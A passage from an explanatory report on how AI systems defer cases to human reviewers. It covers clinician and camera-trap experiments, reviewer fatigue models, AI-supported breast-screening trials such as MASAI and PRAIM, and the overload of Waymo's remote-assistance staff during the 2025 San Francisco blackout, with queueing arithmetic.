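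Familiarity with such tools may affect how clinicians respond to withholding. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher under withholding than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had used one. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the clinicians who had used one were also older and more often physicians. The study was an online survey with a 50-dollar gift card, and clinicians may take more care with real patients.

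### What to tell the reviewer

An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that telling people that a model had deferred to them helped them. It used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model sorts the empty photographs from the rest and defers when its score falls in a middle band. The researchers chose a band that deferred 1% of photographs, which they estimated would cut human work from 302 hours a month to at most three.

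The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 deferred photographs. Each photograph came with no message, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction. Every participant saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
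|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% right | about 57% right |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew the model had deferred expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, though they did not measure this. Showing the prediction hurt accuracy because people relied on it most when it was wrong. The prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model had misjudged and raised it by 5.1 points on those it had judged correctly. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to change.

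Showing predictions probably does less harm in practice than in the study. The researchers picked the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that rate, the loss from showing a prediction alone falls from 1.8 points to about 0.7. The gain from mentioning the deferral is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on this calculation in the same way.

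The two experiments are compatible because their tasks differed. Bondi's participants had one yes-or-no question per photograph, which the model either answered or did not. The clinicians had three questions per patient and saw answers to some of them, so they could read meaning into a missing answer. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool withheld predictions, but they still missed illnesses. A hospital that withholds one prediction out of three could try replacing the blank with a prompt to rule the condition in or out, though neither experiment tested this.

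Withholding some answers can also change how people use the answers they get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, so differences in advice quality could not explain the results. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes abstained, while those who did not tended to accept less. The proposed reason is that people who trust their own judgment get tired from checking advice against it, and they can rest when the AI abstains.

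### A queue of only hard cases

Deferral also changes which cases people see. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to design their system, an individual volunteer agreed with the consensus on 96.1% of photographs. In the experiment, participants were around 60% accurate on the deferred photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because the experiment used different people, who took part online with only brief training. But the model's own accuracy was 97.8% on the photographs it kept and 57.7% on those it deferred, so the deferred photographs were clearly much harder than the full set.

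Without seeing the model's prediction, people were also less accurate on the photographs it had misjudged, getting 50.5% right, compared with 66.3% of those it had judged correctly. With the real mix of deferred photographs, that comes to about 60% right, only two percentage points better than the model. A designer who assumed that reviewers would be right 96% of the time would have expected a gain of 38 points.

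### Reviewers who tire

Workload can lower a reviewer's accuracy further. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the change in performance over a long, repetitive task. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a fall in sensitivity (the share of real problems detected) or a rise in specificity (the share of normal cases correctly passed). A tiring reviewer could therefore miss more problems while raising fewer false alarms, and average accuracy would not show all of the change, as happened with the clinicians.

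*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents a method, called FALCON, that plans for this. After a short warm-up, the reviewer's accuracy follows a falling curve:

w(n) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases the reviewer has handled, excluding those the model decides, m is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway to its floor, and k sets how steeply it falls. With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, k of 0.1 and m of 37.5, accuracy is about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

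Sending a case to the reviewer now makes their later decisions worse, so FALCON has to plan a whole session. It learns by trial and error, earning a point for every right decision, whoever makes it, and incurring a penalty when the reviewer's total share of cases leaves a set range. If the reviewer is already tired, FALCON may decide a hard case itself that it would have sent to them an hour earlier.

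FALCON beat the best method that ignores fatigue on all four image datasets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points of accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. The lead grew to more than four points when the reviewer tired quickly. When the reviewer hardly tired, no combination of person and model beat the better of the two working alone.

All the reviewers in these results are simulated. Each gives the right answer with probability w(n) and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, so every image is equally hard for a given reviewer. FALCON was trained and tested on the same family of w(n) curves, which favors it over its rivals. The only human measurements come from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again came first when the simulated reviewers followed that curve on images of colon tissue, but no person judged any of the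 images it deferred.

It is also uncertain how widely such curves apply. The FALCON paper treats the decline as well documented, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2014 that little was known about it in radiologists. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a trial in British breast screening, describes readers who assess batches of 30 to 50 women without a break, at about two women a minute. Both readers saw each batch in the same order, so if their attention declined, it would be lowest for the same women. The trial was to test whether readers would find more cancers if they saw the batch in different orders. The protocol calls the work skilled but often not intellectually challenging. Deferred cases are probably more challenging, so results from routine screening may not carry over to them.

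### Chow's rule with a changing reviewer

A fixed threshold under Chow's rule, r/c + h, treats the reviewer's error rate h as constant. Suppose a review costs 10 dollars, as before, but h rises from 2% in the morning to 6% by the end of a shift.

| Cost of an error | Line at 2% reviewer error | Line at 6% reviewer error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 7% | 11% |
| 5,000 dollars | 2.2% | 6.2% |

If the system has a 9% chance of error on a case and a mistake costs 200 dollars, the expected loss is 18 dollars when the system decides. Sending the case to a fresh reviewer lowers the expected loss to 14 dollars, with 10 for the review and 4 for the reviewer's likely mistakes. Sending it to a tired reviewer raises the expected loss to 22 dollars. If the system has a 4% chance of error and a mistake costs 5,000 dollars, the expected loss is 200 dollars with the system, 110 with the fresh reviewer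 and 310 with the tired one.

If tiredness depends only on the number of cases handled, the line should be 11% all day. It should not start at 7% and climb to 11%, because a case sent in the morning also tires the reviewer for every case that follows. Suppose the reviewer gets 100 cases and their error rate, h, rises by 0.04 percentage points with each. One extra case at the start then adds 0.04 points to the error rate on each of the 100 cases after it, which is 0.04 expected mistakes, or 8 dollars. Adding 10 dollars for the review and 4 for the fresh reviewer's own errors gives 22 dollars, the same as a case costs at the end of the shift.

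Raising the threshold also shortens the queue. If only 60 cases a day had a chance of error above 11%, the reviewer would finish with an error rate of 4.4%, and the threshold could drop to 9.4%, which would return some cases to the queue. The threshold and queue length therefore have to be worked out together, using error rates measured on deferred cases at different points in a shift.

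## Breast screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists read a scan

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, which covers the Norwegian programme.

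Under standard double reading, two radiologists read every scan, although more than 99% of scans show no cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. If a risk score could identify the scans with those extra cancers, a programme could skip most second readings and miss few additional cancers.

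### Who still looks at each scan

A score can route scans in several ways, and they differ in how much human reading remains.

| Arrangement | Scans with low scores | Scans with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Score sets the number of readers (MASAI, Sweden) | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| Normal tag and warning (PRAIM, Germany) | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with a warning if one passes the scan |
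| AI replaces one reader (ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden) | One radiologist | One radiologist |
| Extra check (GEMINI, UK) | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, then a senior panel if they passed the scan |
| Automation of confident cases (simulations) | Nobody | Nobody |

At least one radiologist sees every scan in all the arrangements except the last. In ScreenTrustCAD, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, AI with one radiologist performed about as well as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, hid the AI's opinion from the ordinary readers. If they cleared a scan that the AI had recommended for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious area marked.

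Clearing the lowest-risk scans without a human reading them would save the most work. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calls a system used this way a "rule-out" device.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading after radiographers had taken their scans. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

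A commercial system called Transpara scored scans in the AI group for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The 368 scans that the system failed to score went through ordinary double reading. Transpara also flagged about the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after looking at the scan themselves. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

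The cutoff score of 10 is a percentile threshold, because the vendor set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. In Sweden, only 7.2% of scans scored 10. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 21% scored 1. The share of scans read twice was therefore smaller than expected from the scale, which can happen with any cutoff calculated on old cases.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
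|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). The difference in recalls was not statistically significant. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated from the first 80,000 women that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have finished the AI group's scans 4.6 months sooner.

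Routing can't explain why more cancers were found, because two radiologists read every scan in the control group. The gain must come from what the radiologists saw (the scores and marks), from the instruction to recall the riskiest women, or from extra care by radiologists who knew which group they were reading. MASAI tested these together. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more likely to recall women where cancer was common and less likely where it was rare. A programme that copied the routing but hid the scores and marks should not expect the same gain.

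Lång and colleagues published results by score for the first half of the AI group's scans and some later ones. These results show why dropping second readings led to so few missed cancers. The last column is a rough estimate, which assumes that adding a second reader increases the number of cancers found by a tenth at every score, about the proportion in the meta-analysis.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans | Second readings per extra cancer |
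|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | About 150 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | About 2,100 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | About 50,000 |

Second readings of the lowest-scoring scans look like a poor use of a radiologist's time. Second readings of scans scored 8 or 9 look about as productive as the average second reading in Europe today, at one cancer per 2,300 readings. Double-reading programmes already accept that yield, so there is a case for reading these scans twice too, which would add second readings for about 16% of all scans. The true gain could be smaller, because the marks on these scans may already help the first reader find some of the cancers a second reader would catch.

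### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. MASAI's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These cancers are often more aggressive. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, because the researchers worried that fewer readings would mean more missed cancers.

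The results came out in January 2026. According to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group over two years and 93 in the control group. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, or 12% lower in the AI group. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range from 35% fewer to 18% more, which narrowly rules out the 20% increase but doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant, and the trial's researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), said the study was too small to show superiority.

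The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (81%) and 262 of the 355 in the control group (74%). Invasive interval cancers were 16% rarer in the AI group. It will take much longer to find out whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Researchers use the interval cancer rate as a stand-in for mortality, according to Lång, who is quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

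### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use the AI

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI but gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the scans of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists read the scans between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI system.

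Two radiologists still read every scan. The system tagged the least suspicious 57% as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The system gave no opinion on the rest.

The researchers wanted to see how the system performed in ordinary use, so they did not randomise. For each scan, a radiologist could open either the AI viewer or the clinic's usual software. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. The worklist showed which scans had a normal tag, and some radiologists read all of those quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the other software for the harder ones. The AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and notes made in it didn't display properly for colleagues using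 other software. As a result of these choices, 59% of the AI group's scans had a normal tag, against 53% of the control group's.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the chance that a scan would be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether it was tagged normal. They then weighted each scan by its estimated chance of having been in the other group, AI or control. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged scans. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.9, so both groups count as 90 scans. A pair that always used AI gets no weight, because it has no control scans for comparison.

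| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were about the same. The weighting more than doubled the relative gain in detection and turned a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. Eisemann and colleagues tested the weighting by simulating the bias, trying other adjustments, and running a placebo analysis in which the true effect should have been zero. The placebo estimate was 0.8%, with a range of about −10% to +12%. The main result held up in these checks, but the weights account only for whether a scan had a normal tag. If radiologists also chose their software according to how suspicious an untagged scan looked, some bias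 would remain.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. It showed 2,233 warnings to radiologists who had just judged a scan normal. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 warnings shown, though an independent second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

### Decision referral and CoDoC

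PRAIM's system grew out of a simulation by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. In their "decision referral" approach, the AI decides alone on scans where it is confident and refers the rest to a radiologist. On past German scans, this approach had 2.6 percentage points higher sensitivity and 1.0 point higher specificity than the average unaided radiologist, and it handled 63% of scans automatically. The same AI was less accurate than the radiologists when it was used alone on every scan.

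Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, went a step further with a system called CoDoC. Decision referral uses the AI's confidence, while CoDoC also uses the radiologists' record, which makes it a form of learning to defer. It doesn't look at any images. For each past scan it needs the AI's score, the radiologists' opinion, and the truth from a biopsy or later follow-up. It then works through these steps:

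1. Group the past scans by the AI's score.
2. In each range of scores, compare the errors the AI made with those the radiologists made, weighting missed cancers against false alarms.
3. Leave the ranges where the AI did better to the AI, and send the others to radiologists.
4. Check the resulting rule on scans held back from the earlier steps.

In the invented example below, 10,000 women had a scan, 72 had cancer, and a missed cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms.

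| AI score | Scans | AI's errors | Radiologists' errors | Weighted harm, AI / radiologists | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 2 missed | 1 missed, 90 false alarms | 100 / 140 | AI |
| Middle | 3,800 | 20 missed | 8 missed, 200 false alarms | 1,000 / 600 | Radiologists |
| High | 200 | 150 false alarms | 6 missed, 40 false alarms | 150 / 340 | AI |

The total harm is 1,250 if the AI decides every case, 1,080 if the radiologists do, and 850 if each decides the cases in the score ranges where they do better. With that split, radiologists would read 38% of the scans. On scans from a UK programme, Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%.

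Simulations like these reuse opinions that radiologists gave when they were reading every scan. Under CoDoC, they would read only scans with risk scores in the middle range. In somewhat similar conditions, the clinicians who had predictions withheld from them missed more illnesses.

Past records also lack biopsy results for women whom the AI would have recalled but the radiologists cleared, so they don't fully show which of these women had cancer. Long follow-up helps, but it can't show whether a cancer that appeared two years later was already detectable at the time of the scan.

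A simulation can also let the AI's decisions stand, whereas real radiologists can overrule them. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the AI flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 automatically would have added up to 301 false alarms to the AI group's 617, an increase of nearly half, though some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

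### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

In PRAIM, screening detected one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. In situ detection was 68% higher, at 1.4 per 1,000 compared with 0.8, while invasive detection was 8% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI's figures are more reassuring. Only 23 of its 76 extra cancers were in situ, and none of those were low-grade, the kind least likely to progress. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits earlier detection.

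In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the control group but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosis by the end of two years. If these cancers were caught early, the control group should catch up at the next screening, when its own have grown large enough to find, but it won't if they were overdiagnosed. Chance probably accounts for part of the difference. Lång and colleagues also note that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it, so detection rates in later rounds will be more informative.

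### Cancers in scans marked low risk

This system makes a confident error when it gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists reading alone found six cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans tagged normal, or about one in 5,800.

The normal tag itself may have affected cancer detection. Radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, based on raw counts of 20 and 25 cancers. They recalled slightly more women from those scans in the AI group, so skipping scans does not fully explain the gap. But the median reading time was 16 seconds for a normal-tagged scan and 30 seconds for an untagged one. A reader who expects a normal scan may miss a faint cancer, which is worth checking in the follow-up data.

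Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with a normal tag to find 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with seven per cancer in the group as a whole. Whether to leave these scans unread depends on how the harm of missing 20 cancers compares with the harm of 1,885 false alarms, as in Chow's rule. Leaving them unread would have cut the number of readings by 57%, but the hours by only about 46%, based on the AI group's average reading times, because normal-tagged scans are quicker to read.

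These counts include only cancers that a radiologist found. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed show up later as interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective work with the same version of Transpara, in which 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening. In MASAI, only one radiologist would have read the scans of the other 55%. Many of those cancers may not have been visible at that screening, since only 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan.

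Screening with AI may be worse at finding invasive lobular cancers, which are sometimes hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists in MASAI found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it, the only common type for which the AI group had fewer. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that a retrospective study did not find lower AI scores for these cancers. Still, an average gain of 29% could hide a loss in one group, as happened with abstention in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

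Adding readers doesn't help if the cancer is invisible on the mammogram, but a different test might. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*) used an AI score to pick women whose mammograms had been judged clear but who looked likely to have a missed cancer. Women in the top 6.9% of scores could join, and half of those who did were randomly given an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had MRI. The trial used the score to ration scarce MRI scans, as MASAI used one to ration second readers.

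### Programmes with one reader

MASAI's results come from one country, one make of X-ray machine and one AI system, with mostly experienced radiologists and a recall rate that is low by international standards. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found no overall change in detection or recalls when AI was added to screening or replaced a reader. Its search stopped in 2024, so it missed MASAI's full results and PRAIM. The studies agree most about workload, so a screening programme has better grounds for expecting AI to save readings than to find more cancers.

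A score threshold may also need resetting in each new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 past scans from England's health service, and the system found more cancers than the first reader did. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. They had to recalibrate the threshold because the live scans differed too much from the earlier ones.

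In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. A clinic there that copied MASAI's rule would still have one radiologist read most scans, but would add a second reader for the 7% or so with the highest scores. By the rough estimate above, this would find one extra cancer for about every 150 added readings, which would be worthwhile. MASAI did not test this, though, because it compared its rule with reading by two radiologists. To save work, the clinic would have to let some scans go unread by any radiologist, and the evidence for that is still retrospective.

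A screening program with one reader per scan could also use the score to tell that reader how far to trust the AI. At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented a system that sorts its predictions into reliably positive, reliably negative, and uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment for the uncertain ones. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that radiologists using the system had a sensitivity of 95% (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73% with standard AI and 62% without AI. Specificity and AUROC did not differ significantly.

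The test is probably weak evidence about everyday screening. Of the scans cleared by radiologists working alone, 66% were truly normal. In real screening that share would be above 99% even if they cleared everyone, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a clinic sees. Radiologists who expect many cancers look harder for them. Bahl called for larger studies and validation in more varied screening populations.

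## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for help

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, sent more requests for help than its remote staff could answer in time. Unlike a mammogram waiting for a radiologist, a robotaxi waiting for advice can hold up traffic, so its operator has to know how many requests will come and how quickly its staff can answer them.

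Waymo calls its deferral system remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car's software sends a specific question, a person replies, and the software can use the advice or reject it. At a traffic light that has lost power, the software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer.

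### The evening of December 20

The outage followed a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights were dark by noon, and that for the first few hours its cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff "almost immediately" had problems with the cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

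At about 5 p.m., requests to confirm dark signals rose well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections that were already jammed. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, describes five such messages in three hours. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., letting passengers finish their trips and telling the cars to pull over or return to their depots in waves. A company spokesperson announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana texted the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear. Service resumed the next day,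 except where the power was still out.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to its filing to the regulator, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The regulator counts such a stop when a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, which fits that percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

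The 1,593 stops are an imperfect measure of the blackout's effect. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the count excludes waits of less than two minutes. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, the cars crossed more than four dark signals for each such stop. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released it three weeks later.

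According to SFCTA, at least three stopped cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the outage. The emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was a second queue, and the blackout had overloaded it too. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, compared that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Waymo's Sam Cooper as saying, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard."

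### One cause, many requests

Staffing plans often rely on independent requests averaging out. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each independently has a 5% chance of sending a request in any five-minute period. They send 40 requests on average and more than 60 well under 1% of the time, so a team that can handle 60 will almost always cope.

If a blackout raises every car's chance of requesting help to 25% at once, the cars send about 200 requests in five minutes, more than three times what the team can handle. The yearly average rises only from 40 requests per five minutes to about 42 if such conditions last for 1% of the year, so a manager who planned from the average would see almost no reason to hire more people.

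Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can't prevent this overload, because each car can be right to ask for help while the requests together exceed what the staff can handle. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

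The size of the fleet matters for the same reason. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when it began operating, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With 50 cars in the city, the blackout in the example would have produced about 12 requests in five minutes. As the fleet grew, the same rule could produce more requests than the staff could handle.

A stopped robotaxi may also cause others to need help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking other robotaxis. But a car already waiting for help is unlikely to send a second request, so the number of waiting requests cannot grow much larger than the fleet. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would, though he was speculating about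 Waymo's case.

### How many requests the staff can take

The highest deferral rate that a team can sustain is

(reviewers × cases each reviewer handles per hour) / (cases arriving per hour).

For robotaxis, a case is any decision on which a car might ask for help, such as crossing an intersection. The following figures are invented. Fifty workers each spend 30 seconds on a request, so each handles 120 an hour and the team handles 6,000. If the cars face 100,000 decisions an hour, the team can sustain a deferral rate of 6%. On an ordinary evening the cars defer 4.5% of decisions, or 4,500 an hour. In a blackout they defer 9%, or 9,000 an hour.

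Waymo's real figures cover only part of this formula. Waymo said that, as of February 17, 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars for each person on duty, and about 34 rides per person per hour. If each request took 30 seconds, as in the example, the staff could answer three or four requests per ride. This suggests they have plenty of capacity on an average day, unless the cars need help very often.

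How often the cars ask for help is not public. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to answer. At the hearing in March, Waymo's representatives also declined to tell supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation. The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Keeping February's ratio with 20,000 cars would take about 470 people on duty at all times, though Waymo might need fewer if each car asked for help less often.

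A team cannot run at its full capacity without making people wait. Utilisation, u, is the share of capacity in use, or requests per hour divided by the number the team can handle. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula for a single worker gives

average wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u).

When one worker is at 50% utilisation and each request takes 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds. At 90% it is nine times as long, because the worker has little spare time to catch up after a chance run of requests. When several workers share one queue, a request waits only if all of them are busy, so waits are much shorter. The table uses the standard formulas for one worker and for the invented team of 50. Its last column gives the service level, which is the share of requests answered within a target time.

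| Capacity in use | Average wait, one worker | Average wait, 50 workers | Started within 10 seconds, 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Over 99% |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 2 seconds | 93% |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 8 seconds | 73% |
| 99% | About 50 minutes | 55 seconds | 22% |

Waits climb steeply for both teams as they near full capacity, but almost all of the large team's increase comes in the last few percent. A large team is more efficient in ordinary times, but its average wait gives less warning of overload. At 90% utilization the average wait is 2 seconds, so a manager watching it may conclude that the team is comfortable. If requests then rise by an eighth, the team passes 100%, and the queue grows for as long as the extra requests keep coming.

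These formulas describe a steady flow, and a surge needs simpler arithmetic. If the invented team of 50 gets 9,000 requests an hour for 20 minutes, 3,000 requests arrive and the team answers 2,000, which leaves 1,000 waiting. The team clears 100 requests a minute, so a request that arrives at that point waits ten minutes. When the blackout ends and requests fall back to 4,500 an hour, the team can clear an extra 1,500 an hour and needs another 40 minutes to empty the queue. The 20-minute surge therefore causes an hour of delays, during which about 6,000 requests wait an average of five minutes each.

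By this arithmetic, detecting a surge early would greatly reduce waiting. If the surge lasted ten minutes instead of 20, the queue would reach 500 and clear in 20 minutes. Total waiting would fall by three quarters, because the queue would be half as long for half the time. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after request volumes became noticeably high. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which is probably the cheapest improvement it could make.

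### A threshold that depends on the queue

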